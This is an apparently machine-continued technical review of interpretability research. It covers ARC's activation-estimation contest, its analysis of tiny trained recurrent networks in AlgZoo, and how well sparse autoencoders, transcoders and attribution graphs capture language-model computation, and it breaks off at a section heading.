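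ARC's K = 3 method, which tracks cumulants up to the third order, worked well in shallow networks. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, its gain fell from 46 times at depth 4 to 1.3 times at depth 32. That gain is probably relative to a simpler analytic method, because at depth 32 the K = 3 method was much less accurate than sampling with the full budget. *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026), another participant's write-up, puts its squared error there at about 8.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 130 times that of plain sampling. Measurements by a different team imply a smaller ratio, about 35 times the error of a well-designed sampler.

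The same write-up attributes the problem to errors that accumulate across layers. The random weights are scaled to keep activations about the same size from layer to layer, so an error in a neuron's estimated mean also reaches the next layer at nearly full size. Each layer then adds a new error by approximating the ReLU. Sampling avoids this buildup because each run computes the exact activations in all 32 layers.

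Correcting the errors one at a time can increase the final error. When one participant replaced a tuned method's estimated variances with the true ones, the final error became 8.5 times as large, apparently because several errors had been canceling each other out. With the true means and covariances at every layer, though, the method would have scored about 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 12 times better than plain sampling. So means and covariances describe the activations well enough to beat sampling, but an algorithm would have to keep them accurate through 32 layers.

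The large budget also favored samplers. jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling at equal computation, which at width 256 meant about 512 passes. At depth 32 the two were about equally accurate. But the analytic method cannot use more computation, while a sampler can continue to 65,000 passes and reduce its squared error by another factor of 127. The analytic method did better in wider networks. At width 64, sampling overtook it at fewer than 24 layers, but at width 1,024 it did not do so before about 48 layers.

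### Better samplers and a hybrid

Many of the strongest published entries used inputs chosen more carefully than random samples. The contest's networks have no bias terms, so doubling an input doubles every activation. An entrant can therefore account for the input's length exactly and only has to average over directions. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used a fixed set of 66,048 directions that cover the sphere very evenly. The squared error was 2.7 times lower than plain sampling's, and speedups such as faster matrix multiplication raised the score advantage to 4.2 times. This isn't a mechanistic estimate in ARC's sense, because the directions are the same for every network and the method assumes that the network behaves similarly in untested directions.

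Other entrants combined such a sampler with an analytic estimate. Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, used a technique called a control variate, which corrects one estimate by using the error in a related one. The team ran its chosen directions through the network and recorded the average activations at layer 9 and at the last layer. It also calculated the layer-9 averages analytically from the weights, with a method that was still accurate at that depth. The difference between the two layer-9 averages shows roughly how unrepresentative the chosen directions were. The team then fitted a linear map R from layer-9 activations to last-layer activations, using 18,432 of the same runs, and applied this correction:

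corrected average = sampled average − 0.75 × R × (sampled layer-9 average − analytic layer-9 average)

For example, suppose a layer-9 neuron averages 0.52 in the sample but 0.50 according to the analytic method. If a last-layer neuron tends to rise by 0.3 for each unit the layer-9 neuron rises, the sampled average for the last-layer neuron is probably too high. The correction lowers it by 0.75 × 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.0045. The factor of 0.75 shrinks the correction because both the map and the analytic estimate contain errors.

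On 50 networks that the team generated, the correction reduced the squared error by 17.6 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 7.8 to 26.3 percent. The full entry scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about seven times better than plain sampling. Most of that improvement came from the choice of directions and from saving computation, so the analytic part helped, but by a fairly small amount.

A later layer is more closely related to the output, but the analytic estimate is less accurate there. *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* used layer 6, where a similar correction reduced the sampling variance by a factor of about 2.4. The same participant calculated that knowing the exact averages at the second-to-last layer would reduce it by a factor of 110. Better analytic estimates at that depth could therefore be very useful even to someone who keeps sampling.

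It isn't clear what method the best Phase 1 entry used. When AIcrowd rescored the public leaderboard in August, two entries with implausibly low errors disappeared from the top. The new leader scored 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, 35 times better than plain sampling, but hadn't published a method. jamesrahenry guessed from the leaderboard figures that the entry's compute use resembled a structured sampler's.

### Wider networks in Phase 2

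For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2. For K = 3, the conjectured limit on cumulant propagation's squared error is proportional to the cube of that ratio, so it became 512 times smaller, whereas greater width does not help plain sampling to a comparable degree.

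Even ARC's example program, which tracks only means and covariances, now beat sampling. It scored 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ on the public leaderboard, compared with about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for plain sampling. It used 2.4 percent of the budget, though using less than 10 percent does not improve the score.

One simple hybrid spent some of the unused computation on sampling. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an estimate that is 75 percent covariance propagation and 25 percent sampling. On 100 public networks, the sampling part by itself had 2.65 times the squared error of covariance propagation. But the two methods' errors were almost uncorrelated, so they partly canceled. If the errors were completely uncorrelated, the blend's squared error relative to covariance propagation would be:

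0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 2.65 = 0.73

The measured value was 0.75, a reduction of about 25 percent.

Tracking the third cumulants helped far more. In September a one-person team, 504aldo, published its K = 3 entry, then in about tenth place, in *Everything we tried*. ARC's factorized algorithm would have used 3.7 times the budget on networks of this size, and the grader replaces any over-budget estimate with zeros. 504aldo therefore had to make the calculation much smaller without losing the information that mattered.

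Each ReLU layer makes the activations less Gaussian. The algorithm stores each layer's contribution to the third cumulants separately and updates it at every later layer, so it ends up handling 15 of them. Keeping only the four newest raised the squared error almost 50-fold, so the effects of early layers are still important at the end. But the older contributions became simpler as they passed through the network. After four more layers, 504aldo could describe them with 384 shared directions instead of 1,024 and lose little accuracy.

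The main stages of the work show where the improvement came from:

| Version | Squared error | Share of budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's covariance example | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Third cumulants, with the calculation reorganized | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Approximate fourth cumulants added | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 49% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Older contributions compressed, with other refinements | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 37% | 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
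| Faster matrix multiplication | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 25% | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The final version never runs the network on an input, and it uses as much computation as about 16,500 forward passes. Plain sampling would need around 3.7 million passes to be as accurate, over 200 times as many. Some of this advantage comes from faster matrix multiplication, which a sampler could use too. Without that speedup, the factor is about 150, still much larger than any published Phase 1 method achieved.

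Sampling had contributed more than the analytic estimate in Phase 1, but it was no longer useful even as a supplement. 504aldo calculated that a hybrid of the two would have to reduce the sampling variance by a factor of at least 33 to improve on the analytic estimate alone, but the best available technique reduced it by a factor of 1.5.

The method depends on constants that 504aldo fitted to other networks. For example, the approximate fourth cumulants use one number per layer, chosen to match eight public networks whose averages were already known. This is reasonable in a contest where every network comes from the same random distribution. It would be harder to justify for a trained model, because an auditor normally doesn't have a collection of similar models with known answers.

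Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote all of 504aldo's code, while 504aldo chose the directions to explore and checked the results. ARC had encouraged this kind of work, partly to see how far AI systems could get on a research problem with a clear numerical target. 504aldo's version is probably not close to the best possible. On September 10, the leading entries had similar or slightly lower errors and used about 15 to 16 percent of the budget. 504aldo tried 25 ideas that failed to close the gap and didn't know what the leaders were doing differently.

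Phase 2 submissions closed on October 17, 2026. According to a participant on AIcrowd's forum, the organizers were due to announce the winners on November 15, but searches in early December found no final results or descriptions of the winning methods. The public scores may not match the final ranking, which depends on a new run with networks no entrant has seen. AIcrowd has said the organizers will publish a report classifying the submitted methods. The report should show whether the Phase 2 leaders also avoided sampling.

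## Tiny trained networks that resist full explanation

Training adds structure that the contest's random networks lacked, and an estimator that ignores this structure can be badly wrong. To study this problem, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released AlgZoo in January 2026, a collection of tiny transformers and recurrent networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand one with 32 weights. After much work on another with 432 weights, they can explain what several of its neurons do, but they can't use this to estimate its accuracy as efficiently as they could by sampling.

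### Two tests of an explanation

In ARC's view, explaining why a trained network performs well means producing a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. In practice, ARC judges the estimate by the matching sampling principle, which compares its squared error with that of sampling when both use the same amount of computation.

Sampling is hard to beat on networks this small. One run of the 432-weight network takes about 5,800 FLOPs, and the network is right 95.3 percent of the time. Ten thousand runs would measure its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points for 58 million FLOPs, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Because an estimate for a single network could be close by luck, ARC's researchers add enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, and average the estimate's squared error over many altered copies.

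The other test, surprise accounting, is ARC's way of deciding whether an explanation is complete. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin flip:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the things someone had to check that turned out to be true for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the network's behavior still looks afterward.

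ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips that all land heads, or 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noting this adds 1 bit to the explanation and reduces the surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, for a total of about 107. The bottom half of the circuit also always computes the opposite of the top half, so one of them must be true. Establishing this takes 23 yes-or-no checks and leaves no surprise, so the total is 23 bits.

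ARC counts an explanation as complete if its total surprise is at most the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. Nobody can measure that number exactly for a trained network, but it can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights. By this standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorized unrelated facts, if no other explanation has a lower total. Surprise accounting doesn't count computation, so a complete explanation could in principle be slow to use. ARC generally expects complete explanations to be harder to find than estimates that match sampling.

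### Ten weights

ARC has spent the most time on the recurrent networks that look for the second-largest number. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and keeps a short list of activations, called the hidden state, which it updates with the same weights at each step:

new state = ReLU(A × old state + B × next number)

After the network reads the last number, a third set of weights turns the hidden state into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is its answer. With d hidden neurons and n numbers, the network has d + d² + nd weights.

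| Weights | Hidden neurons | Numbers to read | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly equal |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate |

The smallest of the three networks receives two numbers, x and then y, and has to point to the smaller one. Rescaling its neurons, which doesn't change its outputs, gives one of them an input weight of +1 and the other −1. If x is positive, only the first neuron is active after the first step, with a value of x. After the second step, the two neurons have these values:

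first neuron = ReLU(y − ax)

second neuron = ReLU(cx − y)

In the trained network, a is between 0 and 1 and c is at least 1. The score for y's position minus the score for x's position is then:

difference = q × second neuron − p × first neuron

Here p and q are positive. The difference should be positive when y is smaller than x and negative when y is larger.

If y is below ax, only the second neuron is active, so the difference is positive and the network is right. If y is above cx, only the first neuron is active and the network is right again. In between, both are active:

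difference = (pa + qc)x − (p + q)y

The network would make no errors here if the two coefficients were equal. They differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the difference changes sign along a line tilted slightly from y = x. The network gives the wrong answer only in the thin wedge between these lines. Negative values of x give three more regions of the same kind, including a second wedge.

Each wedge has an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is the share of a full circle that the two wedges take up:

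error rate = (2 × 1/4,096) ÷ 2π ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the error rate ARC's researchers measured by running the network. The calculation takes a handful of operations, perhaps as many as in one or two runs of the network, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be equally accurate.

The surprise accounting is also favorable. The researchers checked the signs of all ten weights and whether each of the four weights in A was larger or smaller than 1 in size, which adds 14 bits. Checking which coefficient was larger in each of the four outer regions adds 4 more. The coefficients in the two middle regions agree to 1 part in 2¹¹, which adds 11 bits per region. The total is about 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. The 4 bits for the outer regions look redundant, because those comparisons already follow from a being at most 1 and c at least 1, but this hardly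 affects the result. The middle coefficients probably became nearly equal only through training, so 40 bits is a plausible figure for the amount of optimization, and ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

The analysis also shows that setting a and c to exactly 1, and making the other weights match, gives a network of the same size that never makes a mistake.

### Thirty-two weights

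The method for the ten-weight network is close to brute force because it goes through every region in which the network behaves linearly. Each region corresponds to a pattern of active and inactive neurons. The first number can produce only two patterns, depending on its sign, but at every later step each neuron might be active or inactive. That allows at most 8 patterns in the ten-weight network, of which 6 occur. The maximum is 512 for the network with 32 weights and about 4 × 10⁴³ for the one with 432.

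A computer can easily check up to 512 regions, but this takes more computation than a modest number of sampled runs, and every check adds surprise. ARC's researchers reduced the computation by using approximate symmetries in the 32-weight network. Hilton's notes give two estimates of the network's accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and so take different amounts of computation. Both roughly match sampling. The researchers are less sure that they fully understand this network, though they understood it well enough to hand-build an improved version that is right 99.99 percent of the time.

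### The network with 432 weights

Explaining the largest of the three networks region by region is infeasible. Most of the 4 × 10⁴³ patterns probably never occur, but ARC expects the number that do to grow exponentially with the number of steps. At 32 bits each, the 432 weights take up about 14,000 bits, so an explanation that added one bit of surprise per region would fail the test after about 14,000 regions.

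The researchers instead looked for features, as most interpretability researchers would, and they found some very clear ones. Neurons 2 and 4 have almost no input from the rest of the network, and their weights are close to 0, +1 or −1. At each step, they follow these rules:

neuron 2 becomes ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

neuron 4 becomes ReLU(next number − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

The sum of the two neurons is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. If the inputs are 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, neuron 4 goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0, because the second number exceeds the previous maximum by 0.7 and the third doesn't exceed it. Neuron 2 goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1.2, so it stores the maximum from one step earlier.

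Neurons 6, 7 and 1 build on this pair. Neuron 7 computes how far the newest number falls below the running maximum. Neuron 6 does the same with a maximum that leaves out the second-newest number, and neuron 1 with a maximum that leaves out the third-newest. These quantities help with the task because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number.

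ARC's researchers extended the idea to all ten positions and built a network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time, compared with 95.3 percent for the trained one. But the handmade network has 22 hidden neurons instead of 16, and most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in it. The trained network may therefore do the task differently.

### Why the features don't give the error rate

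As with the Max-of-K networks, anyone who knows the task can predict the network's answer with a few comparisons, and here the prediction will be right 95.3 percent of the time. But the only known way to find that percentage efficiently is to run the network. Calculating it from the weights would require understanding the network's mistakes, which the five neurons described above don't explain.

The features help little in predicting the trained network's accuracy. The hand-built network's accuracy, used as a forecast, is 3.7 percentage points too high, and running the trained network on about 35 sampled inputs would typically give a closer estimate.

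The most obvious gap is the other 11 neurons. Most of them have many substantial connections, so researchers can't separate them into small groups as they did with neurons 2 and 4. These poorly understood neurons seem essential, since a reader who experimented with the network found that almost any removal greatly reduced its accuracy. In the Max-of-K transformers, by contrast, the leftover weights were mostly structureless noise with a small effect on the output.

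Size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. The Max-of-K transformer has almost 20 times as many weights as the recurrent network, but ARC published a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy. The estimate roughly follows the cubic proof, except that it approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and it comes much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs do. The transformer has only one layer, while the recurrent network applies a nonlinear function ten times in a row.

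The repeated steps also magnify approximation errors. Describing a weight as "close to 1" may be accurate enough to explain a neuron but too rough to calculate an error rate. For example, if the weights that carry the running maximum forward were 0.98 instead of 1, a maximum set by the first number would shrink by about 17 percent by the end. The largest of ten Gaussian numbers averages about 1.5, so it would shrink by around 0.26. The second- and third-largest numbers are only about 0.35 apart on average, so this error could easily change some answers. The other neurons might correct for the shrinkage, but checking that would require understanding them too. ARC's analysis of the 432-weight network didn't track these errors.

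The methods that work for random networks don't solve the problem either. Cumulant propagation assumes that each neuron adds up many small, nearly independent contributions, which fits poorly with 16 neurons that reuse the same trained weights at every step. The Alignment Research Center has suggested describing trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, which an estimator could then use, though it doesn't think the idea works quite as stated.

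ARC argues that because language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models. This seems right for complete explanations, but forecasts about a large model need not all be harder than forecasts about a tiny one. In the contest, mechanistic estimates became more accurate as networks got wider, and a network with 16 neurons is very narrow.

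### Attempts to meet the challenge

The Alignment Research Center asked readers for a mechanistic estimate of the 432-weight network's accuracy that matches sampling, and said it would consider one a major research breakthrough. Two readers described partial progress in the comments on its post. One found that the inputs to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. This formula accounted for 99.2 percent of the variance, but only around 95 percent in some subsets of the data. The reader hadn't yet worked out how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

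The other reader studied how the network represents that position. After the network reads a large number, its hidden state moves along a spiral as it reads more numbers, and the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position. Another shift in the hidden state, about a quarter as large, indicates whether the largest or second-largest number comes first.

This reader also found that the network's accuracy rises to 100 percent when all but the two largest numbers are set to zero. That made the mechanism much easier to see, but it also removed the errors that an accuracy estimate has to account for. An explanation of only this simplified case would predict perfect accuracy, which is 4.7 points too high. Running the network 20 times would give an estimate about as good.

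ARC asked whether the reader could turn the argument into an estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader then showed that, once you know which neurons are active at each step, the steps after the second large number combine into a single matrix for each pair of positions. The reader didn't estimate the accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had not announced a solution on its website by November 12, 2026. It's unclear how many people or AI systems have seriously tried, so this is only moderate evidence that the problem is hard. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that the organization doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding a network's structure and using it to improve an estimate. The researcher adds that good examples in simple models would be a "huge win" and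 continued failure a "huge red flag".

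## How much of a language model interpretable replacements capture

Language models are too large for the neuron-by-neuron analysis that ARC tried on its tiny networks. Researchers instead train a second, more interpretable network to imitate parts of the model, and measure how well the model works with the imitation in their place. The best imitations so far noticeably change the model's behavior, and most take more computation to run than the parts they replace.

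### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder learns to copy a model's activations while using only a few features at a time. Its encoder turns the activations into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list. A common version keeps only the k largest values:

feature values = k largest entries of (encoder × activations), with the rest set to zero

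reconstruction = decoder × feature values

Training adjusts both parts to bring the reconstruction as close as possible to the original activations. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of k fixed directions, and researchers try to name each direction by reading the text that activates its feature.

There have to be many more features than activations. A model seems to represent many more concepts than it has neurons in a layer, which it can do by letting the concepts' directions overlap (called superposition). An autoencoder needs a unit for each concept to separate them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

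An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not the computation that leads from one point to the next. A transcoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but it learns to predict a perceptron layer's output from its input, so it can replace that layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the perceptron outputs of that layer and every later one.

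The part of the original that the reconstruction misses is the reconstruction error. Researchers often report it as a fraction:

unexplained variance = average squared error ÷ variance of the original

A perfect copy scores 0, and always outputting the average scores 1.

### The computation a replacement needs

Each perceptron layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model, has 10,240 neurons. Each neuron has two lists of input weights and one list of output weights, and every list is as long as the residual stream is wide. One of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined has about 262,000 features for one such layer, with one input list and one output list each. Counting the lists gives the relative amount of computation:

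original layer: 3 × 10,240 = 30,720 lists

transcoder's encoder: about 262,000 lists

transcoder's decoder: fewer than 100 lists, if the software skips inactive features

The encoder has to calculate every feature's value to find out which features are active. The transcoder therefore needs about 8.5 times as much computation as the layer it replaces, or about 17 times if the software doesn't skip the inactive features.

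Smaller transcoders can use about as much computation as the perceptrons they replace. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 36 layers and 12,288 neurons per layer, each with three lists of weights. The transcoder has 32,768 features per layer, of which an average of 10 are active on any token. Its encoder uses 32,768 lists per layer, compared with 36,864 for the original perceptron, and the active features' output lists add about 200. With software that skips inactive features, the transcoder needs about 11 percent less computation than the original perceptrons. Without such software, it needs about 17 times as much as they do, because every feature has a separate output list for each later layer. The attention layers are unchanged either way.

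This small saving comes with a large loss of accuracy, because the transcoder leaves 27 percent of the variance unexplained. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features lowers the error by only about 11 percent. If that trend continued, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features, and the encoder alone would need almost 70 times as much computation as the original perceptrons.

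Training the replacement takes additional computation, but only once. In the Anthropic paper *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for a model with 2 billion weights would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. That is as much computation as running the model on about 95 billion tokens. Forecasts made with the replacement can make up for this only if each takes less computation than a forward pass of the model.

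### Three ways to measure compression

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token of real text. The traditional way to grade an autoencoder is to insert its reconstruction into the model and see how much the loss rises, compared with the rise from setting the same activations to zero. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the formula:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss with zeros − original loss)

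Setting activations to zero can damage a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose the original loss is 2 and zeroing the activations raises it to 12. A reconstruction that raises it to 2.2 recovers 98 percent of that increase, but a rise of 0.2 can be the difference between a good model and a much weaker one.

Inserted at a single layer, the GPT-4 autoencoder recovered 98.2 percent of the loss. But with it in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and their coauthors proposed comparing training computation in this way because they thought loss recovered overstated how good an autoencoder was.

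The training-budget measure has the opposite bias. Late in training, small improvements take a lot of computation, so the measure makes a small rise in loss look large. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), the original small language model had a loss of 2.71. A version with a loss of 2.72 was equivalent to 82 percent of the training budget, and one with a loss of 2.84 to only 27 percent. The measure also doesn't show whether the replacement and the original make the same predictions. A replacement could predict text as well as the original but make different mistakes, and it would then be a poor predictor of the original's behavior.

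*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) treats an explanation as a message and measures its description length, the number of bits needed to send it. The best autoencoder is the one that gives the shortest message while keeping its error below a chosen limit. For example, the perceptrons in Qwen3-8B output 36 × 4,096 numbers per token, or about 1.2 million bits at 8 bits each. Specifying which 360 of the transcoder's 1.2 million features are active takes about 4,700 bits, and their values take about 2,900 more. The message is therefore about 155 times shorter than the raw outputs, not counting the decoder, which only has to be sent once.

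Description length penalizes autoencoders that achieve sparsity and accurate reconstruction without explaining anything. An autoencoder with unlimited features could assign a separate one to every possible activation, so that only one feature was active at a time and there was no reconstruction error. But identifying the active feature would take a great many bits, making the description long. A short description doesn't speed up forecasting, however, because the 155-fold compression is possible only after the model has produced its activations and the encoder has processed them.

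### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Ameisen and colleagues tested how often their largest replacement for an 18-layer research model had the same most likely next token as the original. The replacement used 10 million features in place of all the perceptrons at once, while attention ran as usual. The two models agreed on 50 percent of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement should be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens.

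*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement between a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights and its replacement, on prompts from a narrow set of tasks. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference. Even at this rate, if each token matched independently, the replacement would reproduce a 100-token answer exactly only about 27 percent of the time.

| Replacement | Model | Parts replaced | Result |
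|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, autoencoder | GPT-4 | Activations at one layer | Equivalent to 10% of training compute |
| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer transcoder | 18-layer research model | All perceptrons | 11.5% of variance unexplained |
| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer transcoder | Claude 3.5 Haiku | All perceptrons | 21.7% of variance unexplained |
| Zhuo and colleagues, cross-layer transcoder | Qwen3-8B | All perceptrons | 27.1% of variance unexplained |
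| Bushnaq and colleagues, parameter decomposition | 67-million-weight model | Weights in all layers | Equivalent to 8–27% of training compute |

These figures aren't directly comparable because the models, data and numbers of features differ. For example, the Haiku transcoder had 30 million features, while the Qwen transcoder had 1.2 million. On the same Qwen model, the method Anthropic used left 32 percent of the variance unexplained, so the newer method is a modest improvement.

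### Attribution graphs

Because a replacement model often gives a different answer from the original, Ameisen and colleagues explain individual answers with a local replacement model, built for a specific prompt. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescaled its activations. The local model keeps these values fixed and adds an error term at every layer and token to supply whatever the transcoder missed. Barez and colleagues explain that this version can match the original's activations on that prompt exactly. The match comes from the error terms, so it isn't evidence that the features explain the answer.

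With attention fixed, the features affect one another in a simple way. Each one's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

An attribution graph maps these contributions. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows several parallel paths. One combines the final digits 6 and 9 to get a number ending in 5, while others estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9.

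The graph's replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt through features alone. Ameisen and colleagues present one graph for the 18-layer model as representative. Its score was 0.61, so about 39 percent of the influence started at error terms, which represent what the features leave unexplained. On Qwen3-8B, Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder averaged 0.617 over 100 prompts, compared with 0.589 for a version of Anthropic's method on the same prompts. Completeness is a more lenient measure that gives partial credit when most of a feature's direct inputs are explained. It was 0.80 for the example graph and averaged 0.90 for Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder.

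An attribution graph can't forecast the answer it explains, because it uses attention patterns and error terms that exist only after the model has processed the prompt. Making the graph also takes far more computation than getting the answer. The full method runs one backward pass for each active feature, so a 20-token prompt with about a hundred active features per token needs around 2,000 passes. However, these passes skip the perceptrons, and researchers can save time by tracing only the most influential features.

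*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper from Anthropic, reports that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs don't show why the model attended to particular words, which is sometimes what needs explaining. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because "B" was marked as the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. In another case, the model refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled spelling. The researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

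The transcoder's weights don't depend on the prompt, so in principle they could be used to predict behavior on inputs that nobody has run. This worked fairly well for adding two-digit numbers, where Ameisen and colleagues could check every feature on all 10,000 possible sums. But in general, the weights also connect millions of features that are never active together, and these meaningless connections can be as strong as the real ones. Ameisen and colleagues filtered them out by running the model on a lot of text and recording which features are active at the same time. This only has to be done once, so it doesn't rule out saving computation later. However, the filter misses cases where one feature matters because it keeps another switched off.

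### The residue in sparse autoencoders

If reconstruction error came only from concepts the autoencoder hadn't yet learned, a large enough autoencoder would eliminate it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models. They tried to predict each error from the original activations with a linear map, which is a single matrix multiplication.

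The linear map predicted about half of the typical error, ranging from 15 to 72 percent between autoencoders. The size of the error was easier to predict, and larger autoencoders made large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, when the number of active features was fixed, the part of the error that the map couldn't predict stayed about the same size as the autoencoders grew. If this continues at larger sizes, adding features will never remove that part. Similarly, the error curves in the earlier GPT-4 work fit the data much better with a constant term that extra features don't reduce.

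Engels and colleagues then trained new autoencoders on the two parts of the error separately. The one trained on the nonlinear part had a higher error and its features were harder to interpret, which suggests that this part contains fewer undiscovered concepts. Still, both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

The linear half of the error is a fairly small problem for someone who wants forecasts and doesn't need a readable explanation, because a matrix multiplication can supply it with much less computation than the encoder uses. The nonlinear half is harder to remove. Choosing the active features more slowly and carefully barely reduced it, while using the outputs of autoencoders from earlier layers helped more. In the Qwen transcoder, too, the error is concentrated in the middle of the network. With the same number of active features in every layer, the unexplained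 variance was 5 to 12 percent in the first few layers, over 40 percent in layers 15 to 19, and under 4 percent in the last layer.

### Neurons as features

Reconstruction error can also overstate how much a replacement changes a model's behavior. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in Gemma's perceptron layers, set the others to zero and trained a linear map to correct the output. This had a much higher reconstruction error than transcoders but changed the model's next-token probabilities less. Some of what transcoders are trained to reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on behavior.

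By the same count of lists as before, this replacement takes 25 percent less computation than the original layer, using about 23,100 lists instead of 30,720. It calculates both inputs for all 10,240 neurons, which takes 20,480 lists, but uses only about 60 output lists. The correction adds 2,560. The replacement agrees with the original model more closely than a transcoder does, but still doesn't behave identically. Engineers could use this kind of pruning to speed up a model without trying to understand it.

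In a comparison of 13 published transcoders with the neurons they were supposed to improve on, around half or more of the feature activity in late layers came from features that closely matched a single neuron. When two transcoders with a million features each were trained from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features appeared in both. That is close to the number of neurons in the original layer, which is 20,480 if positive and negative activations count separately. The remaining features may still be useful, since some pick out specific phrases that no neuron does, but they depend heavily on randomness in training.

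### Models trained to be readable

Another way to avoid reconstruction error is to make the language model itself easier to interpret. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers, in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, they deleted as many parts of the model as they could while keeping the loss on the task below a set level. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models of similar overall ability.

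*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. But the sparse models take at least a hundred times as much computation as dense ones, both to train and to run. Better software could skip more of the zeros, but Gao and colleagues don't expect scattered connections ever to be as efficient as dense matrices. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

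To explain an existing dense model, the same team trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote, which suggests that the two models represent the quotation mark type in corresponding ways. However, running the sparse model to forecast the dense one would waste computation.

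Some newer designs may lose less performance. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons can be active instead of how many weights can be nonzero, and finds that moderately wider layers can make up for even extreme sparsity. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains a finished model to use fewer attention connections while keeping its performance. The new connections match the old ones better than chance, but only to a limited extent. The result is partly a different model, so a circuit found in it might not explain the original.

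### Splitting up the weights

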